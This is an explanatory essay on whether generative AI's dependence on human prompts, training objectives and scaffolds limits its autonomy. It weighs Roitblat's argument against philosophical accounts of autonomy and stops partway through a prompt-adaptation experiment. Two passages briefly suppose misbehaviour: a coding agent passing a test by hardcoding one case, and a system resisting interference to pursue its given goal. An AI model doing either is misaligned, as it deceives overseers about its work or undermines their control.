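# How generative AI depends on human prompts, task specifications and objectives, and whether that dependence limits its autonomy

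## What people supply to a generative model, and two meanings of autonomy

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or other material using statistical patterns in many examples. The best-known kind is the large language model, which writes text one small piece at a time and is used in chatbots and coding assistants. Human input shapes what a generative model does, from its design to its daily use. People design the network, collect and clean the data, choose the quantity that training increases or decreases, write standing instructions, set the task and check the answer.

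Companies also give these models tools, let them work unattended for long stretches, and call the result an agent. Some researchers object that a system that depends so heavily on people cannot act autonomously at all. Herbert Roitblat uses the term "anthropogenic debt" for the human contribution that a machine would have to replace. Whether the objection holds depends a good deal on which inputs count as dependence and what autonomy means.

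A small coding job can illustrate both what people supply to a generative model and what autonomy means. A programmer tells a coding agent that a test called test_invoice_total is failing and asks it to fix the problem. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. A few minutes later, the agent has changed one line in one file and the test passes. The programmer has done nothing since making the request.

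### From design to a base model

Engineers first choose the architecture, which is the network's layout and size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of the recent successes are "decoder" models, which predict what comes next from what came before. These models have from millions to more than a trillion adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Engineers also choose the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, the word fragments that the model handles.

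Developers next curate the training data, which involves selecting, filtering, writing and labelling it. They take snapshots of the web, give extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books, strip out menus and boilerplate, delete duplicates and filter for hate speech. Some of these choices have unintended effects. Van Duijn and colleagues note that automated filters can remove legitimate text in African American English. The Pile, a widely used corpus, contains GitHub repositories alongside medical papers and philosophy texts, so a model trained on it has been trained on many software tests, and the code that made them pass, before anyone asks it to fix a failing test.

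Training then needs an objective, a quantity to increase or decrease. For a language model it is the next-token loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a training text, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The term $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to lower the total loss. People choose the formula, the tokenizer, the texts that supply every $x_t$ and the optimisation algorithm, but the algorithm sets the values of $\theta$.

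Textbooks call this stage "self-supervised" because the next token serves as the label, so no one has to label anything. People wrote most of the corpus, however, so the loss mostly measures how badly the model predicts what people wrote. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) derives the same formula from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lowering $L$ moves the model's predictions closer to the text.

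### Later training on examples and rewards

The result is a base model, which is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A base model given the programmer's message might well continue it with more complaints about the test.

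Developers correct this with up to three kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model requests paired with good answers written by people or stronger models. In preference tuning, people compare several answers to the same request, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict which one they would prefer. Where a program can check the answer, as tests can for a coding agent, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, the checking program (the "verifier") marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes successful attempts more likely. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, developers often skip preference tuning for this kind of work.

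The usual objective for reinforcement learning is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

and training tries to make it large. The symbols are these:

- $x$ is a prompt from $D$, a collection of tasks that the trainers assemble.
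- $\pi_\theta$ is the "policy", which is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The optimiser adjusts its parameters $\theta$.
- $y$ is a response that the model produces.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that response. Trainers decide where it comes from: a reward model built on human comparisons, or a verifier.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, here over tasks and responses.
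- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes it. The KL term is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part.
- $\beta$ is the price of drifting away from the reference. Trainers pick the number.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with $\beta = 0$ the objective no longer refers to the starting model. The model may then lose abilities it had before.

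The penalty ties the trained model to the model it started from. The policy that maximises $J$ is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the total is one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference toward high-reward responses. Suppose the reward is 1 when the test passes and 0 when it fails, and the starting model finds a working fix once in a thousand attempts. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy succeeds about 0.27% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ about 96% of the time. If the starting model never finds a fix, no value of $\beta$ helps, since any multiple of zero is zero. In practice, the same problem arises when working fixes are too rare to turn up among the sampled attempts.

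So reinforcement learning depends heavily on the data used in earlier training. For this reason, many developers now add a stage called mid-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as further training on curated mathematics, science and code, which teaches the model habits, such as checking and backtracking, that reinforcement learning can later amplify.

### The scaffold, the prompt and the check

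A trained model only turns input text into output text. To open a file or run a test, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the scaffold OpenAI built for Codex, its coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a request to use a tool, such as a command to run, or a message for the user, which ends the loop. After a tool request, the scaffold carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

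The programmer's sentence is a small part of that first prompt. The prompt begins with a system message whose content OpenAI's server controls, instructions that ship with the software (unless the user substitutes others), and a list of tools. These are followed by a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and a note of the current folder. The prompt also includes the user's own standing instructions, from files such as AGENTS.md (InfoQ, 2026). The programmer probably wrote none of this that day, and may never have read most of it. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, complain that development teams bury decisions about an agent's permitted actions in prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies when they should state them openly as requirements.

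The last input is a way to check the result. Here the check is mostly a test that the programmer or a colleague wrote, perhaps years ago. The test is an incomplete task specification, because an edit that made the function return the expected number only for this one invoice would also pass. A careful programmer therefore reads the change before accepting it.

For the repaired invoice code, the contributions come out roughly as follows.

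| Source | Contribution | When |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers | Architecture, data curation, objectives, example answers, rewards, the value of β | Before use |
| Deployer | Scaffold, system prompt, built-in tools, permission rules | Before use |
| User | The code, the test, standing instructions, any extra tools | Mostly before use |
| User | The request, any approvals, the decision to accept the edit | During use |
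| Model | The diagnosis, the sequence of commands, the edit, the closing message | During use |

In practice, these roles overlap. OpenAI both trains and deploys the model behind Codex, and a user who edits the configuration file does some of the deployer's work. The table also leaves out everyone who wrote text for other purposes that was later used for training.

### Inputs before use and inputs during use

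The last column of the table matters most for the dispute about autonomy. An input belongs to the period before use if it is in place when the run begins, and to the period during use if a person has to supply it during the run. The system prompt belongs to the period before use because its author doesn't have to be present, even though the model processes it in every run. An approval belongs to the period during use because a person has to give it while the run is under way.

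Writers reach different verdicts on the same machine depending on whether they start from what people supply or from what the machine does with it. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* rejects the common idea that a machine-learning system is autonomous because it creates its own rules, since people define the algorithm, determine the data and specify the task. By that standard, the coding agent is not autonomous, and no improvement in its debugging could make it so. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) considers only what happens after the request. It calls an agent autonomous with respect to a task if the agent can turn the request into a successful series of actions without the user stepping in. The coding agent was autonomous in this sense when it fixed the test, though it might not be if asked to redesign the billing system.

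The request is an awkward case because it arrives during use and nothing happens without it. Yet the programmer could write a script that starts the agent whenever a test fails overnight. The agent would then seem to act unprompted because no one had typed a request, but the script would still be human input, supplied earlier. Many demonstrations of "unprompted" behaviour similarly leave open whether human input was absent or was supplied at another point.

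What counts as "before use" also depends on the version of the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that developers keep collecting preferences and revising reward models after release. A product can therefore receive human input for years, even though each run receives almost none.

### Operational autonomy and goal autonomy

Engineers and philosophers use the word "autonomy" differently, as Totschnig (2019) explains in *Fully autonomous AI*. In robotics and AI, it generally means the capacity to operate without human guidance, on the assumption that the machine has a fixed purpose. A self-driving car chooses its own manoeuvres but not the purpose of driving people safely from one place to another. In philosophy, following Kant, an autonomous agent gives itself the law, meaning that it chooses its own goal or principle of action. The psychologist Castelfranchi (1995) had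 earlier distinguished similarly between executive and motivational autonomy in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*.

Operational autonomy is carrying out a task over many steps without a person intervening. Goal autonomy is choosing which ends to pursue, as well as how to reach ends that someone else set. Official definitions mostly concern operational autonomy. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) quotes guidance from the US standards agency NIST that calls a system fully autonomous if it can accomplish its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention". Under this definition, a system can be fully autonomous even though someone else defines its scope and mission.

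The coding agent has considerable operational autonomy but very little goal autonomy. It may adopt goals along the way, such as finding where the code rounds the total, but these are instrumental subgoals that serve the programmer's goal. The line between the two kinds of autonomy is less clear when a request is vague, because the agent then has to decide what the goal is. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which covers supply chains, includes interpreting goals in what the agent takes over at the highest levels of autonomy, though a person owns the goal at every level.

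*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts an agent as autonomous if nobody keeps authority over its pursuit of its goals, wherever those goals came from. A car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is therefore "delegated", however well it drives, while an agent whose maker wrote its goals and then gave up all control over them is autonomous. Unlike the other two definitions, this one depends on whether anyone can still stop the agent. But it also means that even a very simple program would become autonomous if its maker gave up control of it.

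### Five levels of autonomy

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, measures autonomy by how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It ranks agents by the role left to the user. Applied to the failing test, the levels look like this:

1. **Operator.** The programmer does the debugging and calls on the agent for a suggestion or a line of code.
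2. **Collaborator.** The two share a plan and divide the work. The programmer can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and makes the repair, but asks for advice, for instance on which rounding rule the firm uses. The programmer steers by sending comments.
4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the programmer only when it meets an obstacle that it cannot clear, needs a password, or wants to do something consequential.
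5. **Observer.** The programmer can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

An agent that must ask before running certain commands but otherwise works on its own is at level 4. The essay proposes placing an agent on the scale by letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding help step by step until it reaches a chosen success rate.

Every level of this scale describes operational autonomy. The essay defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, so even a level 5 agent starts with someone else's goal. If the user is another AI system, as it may be, one has to trace the request back through the chain to find where a person was involved.

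*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, reproduces a different scale that comes closer to measuring goal autonomy. It scores "volition", or initiative, from 0 for a system that is "fully prompt-dependent" to 4 for one that sustains self-directed activity across contexts. A system that launches multi-step plans independently scores 3. The coding agent could plausibly reach that score for repairing the invoice code, even though the programmer gave it the goal.

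## The argument that dependence on people rules out autonomy, and the replies

The most developed version of the objection comes from Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. Models that depend on people this heavily, he writes, "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control, and cannot be generally intelligent". His main subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can handle the full range of problems people handle. Autonomy comes in as something such a machine would need. He doesn't number his premises, but his reasoning about autonomy runs roughly like this:

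1. An autonomous system structures its own problems. It works out what the problem is, how to represent it and what would count as a solution.
2. For today's generative models, people do all of that.
3. The model's own contribution is to adjust its parameters by gradient descent, the step-by-step lowering of a loss.
4. Adjusting parameters cannot produce a new way of structuring a problem. That takes insight, and nobody knows a method for it.
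5. So today's models are not autonomous (from 1 and 2).
6. More training of the same kind will not make them autonomous (from 3 and 4).

Roitblat writes mostly about the human contribution and insight, and much less about why an autonomous system must structure its own problems. He supports that requirement mainly with an analogy: a runner who drives to within a few feet of the finish and then walks across has not run a marathon. The remark about escaping control needs a separate argument, because a system could pursue a goal that people gave it and still resist interference as a means of achieving that goal.

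### How much of the structure people supply

Roitblat lists seventeen human contributions to a generative model's problem solving and one from the machine, "parameter adjustments through gradient descent". The human contributions include the training data, the number and types of layers, the optimisation method, the training task, human feedback and the prompt. He emphasises the prompt, citing a diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues in which researchers had refined the model's prompt at length.

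The count of seventeen to one is less decisive than it sounds, because it gives "training data" the same weight as "temperature", a setting for how random the output is. When people supply each item is more informative. At most three of the seventeen (the prompt, the temperature and the choice of problem) are supplied during use, and people finish the rest before the run begins. A script or a default setting can supply even those three.

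Roitblat takes the idea of structure from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Simon calls a problem well structured to the extent that it has certain features, including a definite test for any proposed solution, a mechanical way to apply the test, and a "problem space" that can represent the starting state and the goal. Chess fits this description, but climate change doesn't, since people disagree even about whether the problem is to remove carbon from the air or to stop adding it. Roitblat argues that when AI seems to solve an ill-structured problem, a person has usually turned it into a well-structured one first.

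Roitblat uses the example of Bongard problems. Each shows two groups of six drawings and asks which feature all the drawings in one group share and all those in the other lack. The answer could be any visual relation. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev trained a network on a million images made from 24 kinds of shape. He then changed the question so that the system only had to pick which of two images belonged with the left-hand group, and it did passably well. Roitblat credits Kharagorgiev with the result, which seems right for that system.

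Simon would not have drawn the wider conclusion. He thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was "vague, fluid and not susceptible to formalization", and *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* finds no reason to think AI would need new concepts or techniques to work on ill-structured ones. He also held that how well structured a problem is depends partly on the solver's power. "Fix the failing test" would have been far too vague for Kharagorgiev's network. A coding agent that can read the whole repository and run the test has a goal state, a set of moves and a way to check the result. The programmer supplied the test but did not lay out the problem space, most of which the agent found by inspecting the repository.

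Roitblat also borrows a formula from Domingos's *A Few Useful Things to Know About Machine Learning* (2012): learning = representation + evaluation + optimization. Roitblat says that people provide the first two terms and the machine only optimises. But he uses "representation" in two senses. In Domingos's paper it means the hypothesis space, the set of classifiers that a learner could learn. Roitblat also uses it to mean a way of seeing a particular problem, as when someone first thought of chess as a tree of branching moves. The designers of a language model choose its hypothesis space when they fix the architecture. That doesn't mean they choose how the trained model represents a chess position or an invoice, because training determines that.

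### Whether the machine only does gradient descent

Gradient descent sets a model's parameters during training, but the term doesn't describe what a trained model does with a task, because the parameters stay fixed in ordinary use. No gradient descent takes place while the coding agent looks for the line that rounds the invoice total. Roitblat describes this stage as "paraphrasing training text", and researchers can check that by looking inside models.

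*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, covers several such studies. In one, Yang and colleagues found a three-stage mechanism that models use to continue abstract patterns such as ABA or ABB. Components in the early layers convert each token into a variable, A or B, whatever the word is. Those in the middle layers use the pattern to predict the next variable, and those in the later layers convert it back into a word. A simple decoder could read the variable from the model's internal state with over 98% accuracy, even when tested on entirely different tokens. The mechanism appeared in three model families, but four versions of the older GPT-2 lacked robust components for the early stage and did poorly at the task.

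People chose the architecture, the training text and the loss, but gradient descent produced that mechanism without an engineer designing it. Roitblat's list also overstates the human contribution by including "representations of words as tokens and vectors". People choose the tokenizer and the length of the vectors, but training sets the numbers in them.

The mechanisms a model learns still depend on its training data, however. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, cite work by Niu and colleagues on a simple pattern-completion task, in which a model sees random tokens A and B and later has to produce B after A. Models do worse at this when the tokens were rare in the training text. If they had learned a fully general procedure, the rarity of the tokens should make no difference. So "only gradient descent" understates what the machine contributes,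 though that contribution still depends on what people happened to write.

### The mutilated checkerboard and the claim about insight

Roitblat uses an old puzzle to show what he thinks parameter adjustment cannot do. A checkerboard has 32 black squares and 32 red ones, and 32 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover it. Two opposite corners, both red, are then cut off. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares.

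One way to find out is to try. The full board has more than 12 million different coverings, so a person would soon give up, but a computer could work through the possibilities for the cut board and report that none succeeds. That answer would hold for this board only. The better way takes four steps:

- Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so every domino covers one black square and one red square.
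- Therefore 31 dominoes cover 31 black squares and 31 red squares.
- The cut board has 32 black squares and 30 red squares.
- So no arrangement can cover it.

The same reasoning works on a board of any even size. Removing two red squares from an $n \times n$ board leaves $n^2/2$ black squares and $n^2/2 - 2$ red ones.

The colours play no part in the rules. A plain white board would pose exactly the same puzzle, and the solver would have to think of colouring it. Until that happens every attempt fails, and no failed attempt looks closer to success than the last. This is what Roitblat means by an insight problem: the work lies in finding a new representation, and there is no gradient to follow towards it. (He slightly oversells this one. The colour count can prove that a covering is impossible, but equal numbers don't prove that one exists. Remove both neighbours of a corner square and two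 squares of the other colour elsewhere, and the count balances while the corner stays stranded.)

Roitblat then quotes a metaphor from Kaplan and Simon, in which someone searching for a diamond in a dark room can keep groping along the floor or start searching for the light switch. Roitblat says current models can do either but cannot change from one to the other unless their designers built in both. Yet Kaplan and Simon describe both as searches. If insight is a search among representations, gradient descent does not rule it out in advance, and whether a model can do it is an empirical question.

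Some researchers are now looking for cases where a model changes its representation of a problem during use, without a person supplying the change. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses Mystery BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle with its familiar vocabulary swapped for unrelated words. Ordinary instruction-tuned models fall to near-zero accuracy on it. The paper's hypothesis is that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, gradually revise their internal representations of the puzzle's objects as they work.

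The checkerboard problem can't settle the dispute, because its solution is widely available online and a model may recall it. Roitblat accepts this and predicts more specifically that current models would not be able to solve insight problems that have no known answer. If that prediction covers open problems in general, it failed within about a year. Even sceptics such as Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, acknowledge that AI has correctly solved open problems in mathematics, including some posed by Paul Erdős.

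Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the narrower claim that models solved these problems without insight. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's judgement that the results mostly reflect fast search and recombination of existing techniques, and they add that some Erdős problems stayed open because few people had tried them. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) placed a batch of these solutions between known techniques and clever new tricks, but closer to known techniques. This seems a fair description of the early results. Later in 2026, AI systems proved much harder results, and the obscurity of the problems doesn't explain those successes.

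Roitblat answers evidence of this sort by arguing that a correct result never reveals the method behind it, so success on a test cannot show intelligence. That warning is sound for multiple-choice benchmarks, but mathematicians can read the reasoning in a proof and judge whether it introduces a new way of representing the problem. If the warning also applied to proofs, no achievement could count against his claim about insight.

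### Emergent abilities and learning from the prompt

Roitblat also cites *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), by Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues. He takes it to show that language models only follow instructions and cannot master new skills on their own.

"Emergent" abilities are ones that small models lack and large models have, and they sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an early case in which accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. When Bonial and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 3 70B the text "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", it continued with 12, following the examples' rule of adding the two numbers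 and then adding one more.

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon models on 22 tasks. Without instruction tuning or examples in the prompt, the models did barely better than guessing on all but two tasks, one of which relied on memory and the other on grammar. Instruction-tuned models could do many tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues suggested that tuning lets an instruction trigger the same in-context process that examples do. In about 1,000 experiments, they found a large overlap between the tasks that tuned models solved from instructions and those that untuned models solved from examples.

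That was a reasonable interpretation of those models, but they belong to an earlier generation. By the time of the survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4% on grade-school mathematics and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on PhD-level science questions. The survey took these scores as a reason to doubt that the findings were still relevant. Both models are now old too. The high scores show that users no longer need to supply worked examples, but they don't refute a theory about what happens inside the model.

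Later work on the mechanism has had mixed results. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), by some of the same researchers, compares instruction-tuned models with base models and concludes that scale makes models better at drawing on their training data, without producing anything "emergent". Wang and colleagues, whom the survey also covers, checked how closely the outputs of Pythia models followed the frequency of related phrases in the Pile, the corpus they were trained on. Bigger models followed the corpus more closely on trivia questions, but less closely on mathematical word problems and translation. The result for word problems is some evidence against Roitblat's view that models solve them because the training set contains similar problems.

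Bonial and colleagues, one of whom worked with Lu, now defend a middle position they call "context-directed extrapolation", in which the training data supplies a model's abilities and the prompt selects among them. They add that models will never gain agency through in-context learning, because the user's examples always limit what the models do. But they restrict their claims to text-only models and exclude agents with tools, where feedback and stored state can change what a model is capable of. Their argument therefore can't show that the coding agent lacks autonomy. After its first few steps, most of the text that directs the agent consists of command output and its own earlier messages. Error reports, which nobody has to write, can steer a model much as examples can.

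### Where abilities come from and what a system needs in use

Even if Roitblat is right about where a model's abilities come from, and people supplied all of them, it would not follow that the model needs people while it works, just as a surgeon who needed teachers can now operate without them in the room.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat autonomy as one of seven dimensions of agency, alongside capacities such as planning and learning. They define it as exercising the other six more or less without outside control. One of their examples is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it improved as they removed human input. People still supplied the rules and the definition of winning before training began, but AlphaZero needed no human games to learn from and no human advice to play.

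Roitblat could reply that running unattended is easy, since even a music box does it. He would be right, so operational autonomy alone doesn't answer him. But a coding agent differs from a music box in how it responds to what happens, and a list of who built what doesn't capture that difference.

His standard also seems to exclude people, which is a larger difficulty. No one invents the language they think in. Evolution gave people hunger, fear and a desire for company, and Chai and Railton observe that human agents acquire most of their knowledge, skills and goals through social learning. A student who solves an equation in relativity uses a representation that Einstein created and algebra that took centuries to develop, so no student would be autonomous if inherited structure ruled out autonomy.

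One problem with Roitblat's argument is that it compares AI with humanity as a whole. He takes his measure of general intelligence from Simon and Newell, who spoke of the range of problems "to which the human mind has been applied". Humanity created its own representations over thousands of years, but very few individuals have contributed even one of any importance.

People and AI models differ, however, in a way that supports part of the argument. Evolution had no purpose for anyone, but a company trains a model for its own purposes and can retrain it if the result disappoints. Parents also have purposes for their children, but the children grow up and some of them refuse. Roitblat's premise fails as a claim about where structure comes from. The argument still raises the issues of who has power over the system now and whether it could ever reject the aims it was given, but his list of contributions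 doesn't address either.

### The reply that intelligence does not need autonomy

In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that large language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the first two.

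In a passage that Will Conner quotes in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concede that present-day models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", and that coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task. But they deny that this lack of autonomy matters for intelligence. They argue that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gave accurate answers only when asked, would still have been intelligent.

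Roitblat thinks dependence on people rules out both general intelligence and autonomy. Chen and colleagues reject the first claim but more or less grant the second, at least for the systems of early 2026, so their commentary offers little support to anyone defending the autonomy of AI agents.

Critics objected to the separation itself. Conner finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively, and says the oracle comparison hardly engages with that idea. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that Chen and colleagues shift their definition. They begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then set aside some of those tasks as "anthropocentric". Story is writing about bodily skills, but the point also applies to goals. Deciding which questions are worth asking is a cognitive task that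 people do every day, and the oracle never does it. Chen and colleagues could reply that their definition requires only "almost" all such tasks. The oracle shows that something can be intelligent without starting anything, but it is weaker evidence about *general* intelligence as they define it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the original definitions of AGI included autonomous goal-directed behaviour, and that current models lack persistent goals and "depend extensively on human scaffolding" for formulating tasks, evaluating results and correcting errors. Their argument is close to Roitblat's, but it concerns inputs that people can observe in deployed systems, so it is easier to test than a claim about the origin of representations.

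The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that behaviour is evidence of intelligence only when considered alongside whatever else we know about how a system came about and works. He therefore thinks we can infer intelligence from an unassisted human's behaviour but not from the same behaviour in a present-day computer. A big enough look-up table could hold a good answer to every possible typed question, yet only the people who programmed it would be intelligent. A commenter on Leiter Reports says the same of language models, attributing the intelligence to the people whose writing the software aggregates rather than to the software. Maudlin is right about inference, but his point doesn't show that a language model resembles the table. Someone has to put every answer into a table, whereas Bonial and colleagues describe models that read one definition of a made-up phrase, "winking at pringles" (to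 indulge in frivolity), and then correctly interpreted new uses of it without anyone having stored the answers.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that generative AI depends on people at both ends of the process. The human is "the first and last node in the network" because a person writes the prompt and a person has to make sense of the output. This describes a chatbot well but a coding agent less well, since a compiler or test suite checks much of what the agent writes. Salvaggio partly acknowledges this when he grants that code either runs or doesn't.

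*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question of whether machines have human-level intelligence more than any answer to it. It argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer will inevitably be yes in one sense and no in another. Much the same seems true of autonomy, and philosophers have distinguished the senses of that word more carefully than AI researchers have.

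### Whether autonomy needs goals that begin with the agent

Roitblat says a model would have to create its own representations and evaluations. An evaluation is a standard of success, so this comes close to requiring the model to choose its own ends. Chai and Railton agree that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, and that natural agents revise their end goals as well as their plans. But on most philosophical accounts, autonomy depends on how the agent relates to a goal, who else controls the agent, or whether the agent has anything at stake, rather than on where the goal came from.

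Immanuel Kant's view that an autonomous will gives the law to itself supports Roitblat less than it first seems to, because Kant did not mean that such a will invents its own desires. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a person who simply follows inclination is heteronomous, or governed from outside, even if nobody else put the inclination there. A person is autonomous when they act on a principle because reason could will it as a law for everyone. Having aims that people trained into it therefore does not specially disqualify a model, since humans do not choose to feel hunger either. But the model would have to act on a principle *because* it recognised the principle as valid, and a model trained to produce principled-sounding text may produce it without any such recognition. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant also mocks a conception of freedom that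 would apply equally to a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that keeps moving on its own once someone has wound it up. He would presumably have made the same objection to much operational autonomy.

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) sets a weaker requirement for autonomy. People have desires about which of their other desires should move them. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire, while a willing addict is content to act on it. Frankfurt uses the word "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it. On this view, it doesn't matter how someone acquired a desire, or even their endorsement of it. A model whose aims came from training could qualify as autonomous if it had some higher-level state that favoured those aims and could block others. A model that just does whatever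 its training makes most likely would be a wanton, however sophisticated its plans.

Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), thought the history of a person's desires did matter. He defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them, and he required that the reflection be one's own. Education can strengthen a person's critical faculties, while hypnosis and manipulation bypass them. This requirement is a problem for trained models, because the same process that instils an aim can instil approval of it. If developers reward a model for saying that it values honesty, the statement is weak evidence that it does. A commenter on Leiter Reports makes a similar point about consciousness, arguing that because developers fine-tune models to deny being conscious, the denials are not evidence either way. Applying Dworkin's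 test would mean finding out whether a model can examine an aim and reject it for reasons its trainers had not rewarded, which experiments could in principle investigate.

Feminist philosophers developed relational accounts of autonomy partly in reaction to the idea that an autonomous person needs nobody. The essays in Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's *Relational Autonomy* (2000) start from the fact that people form their values, and their ability to reflect on them, through dealings with others. On such a view, "anthropogenic debt" describes the normal condition of every autonomous agent, and Roitblat is asking for an independence that no one has ever had. But relational accounts can be stricter about an agent's present circumstances. Marina Oshana argues in *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006) that people are not autonomous if others hold power over how they live, even if they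 are content with the arrangement. A deployed model's owner can rewrite its aims, copy it or delete it, so by Oshana's standard the model is not autonomous, and would not be even if it had somehow written all its goals itself.

All these accounts assume there is a self that reflects or is dominated. Another commenter on Leiter Reports doubts that "an LLM" is a single thing, since only human convention separates one version of a model from the next, or one person's conversation from another's. Candidates for the coding agent's self include the file of parameters, a single run, and the whole product, including its scaffold, and it isn't obvious which of these could have an aim of its own.

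Enactivists explain mind through the activity of living bodies, and their account of autonomy excludes today's models. Francisco Varela and later Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that an organism marks itself off from its surroundings by continually producing its own parts, and that this also gives it norms. A bacterium swims towards sugar, which is good for the bacterium because without food it falls apart. When a coding agent's work fails a test, that is bad for the programmer and perhaps for the firm's customers, but the agent's parameters stay the same whether the test passes or not.

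One might answer this objection by making a model earn the money for its own servers, so that it would stop running if it failed. Enactivists would probably reply that the model still doesn't build or repair itself, and that someone else arranged the threat. But their standard is odd for Roitblat's purposes, because a bacterium meets it despite inheriting all its norms and never choosing an end. A model that created its own representations and evaluations, as he asks, would still fail the enactivist standard, because it could do badly by its own scoring rule and lose nothing.

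## Experiments that change the prompt

Of the seventeen human contributions on Roitblat's list, the prompt is the easiest to experiment with. Retraining a model on different data is expensive, but anyone can keep the model fixed, change the prompt and compare the outputs. The results so far look contradictory. In one large experiment, people's prompts accounted for about half of an improvement, and in another, the style of the prompt made almost no difference.

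### Copying a picture

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 1,893 people who took part online in December 2023. Each participant saw one of 15 target images and tried to reproduce it with an image model. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the analysis used the first ten. The model worked from the text alone and kept no memory of earlier attempts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth.

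The experimenters randomly gave each person one of three systems without saying which. One was DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI image model, and another was its successor, DALL-E 3. The third was DALL-E 3 with a language model, GPT-4, silently rewriting each prompt before the image model received it. (Rewriting was the default for DALL-E 3, and in the second condition a hidden instruction suppressed most of it.)

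Jahani and colleagues scored the results with CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Because the same prompt gives different pictures each time, they generated ten images from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target by 0.0164, or about 0.19 standard deviations, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer.

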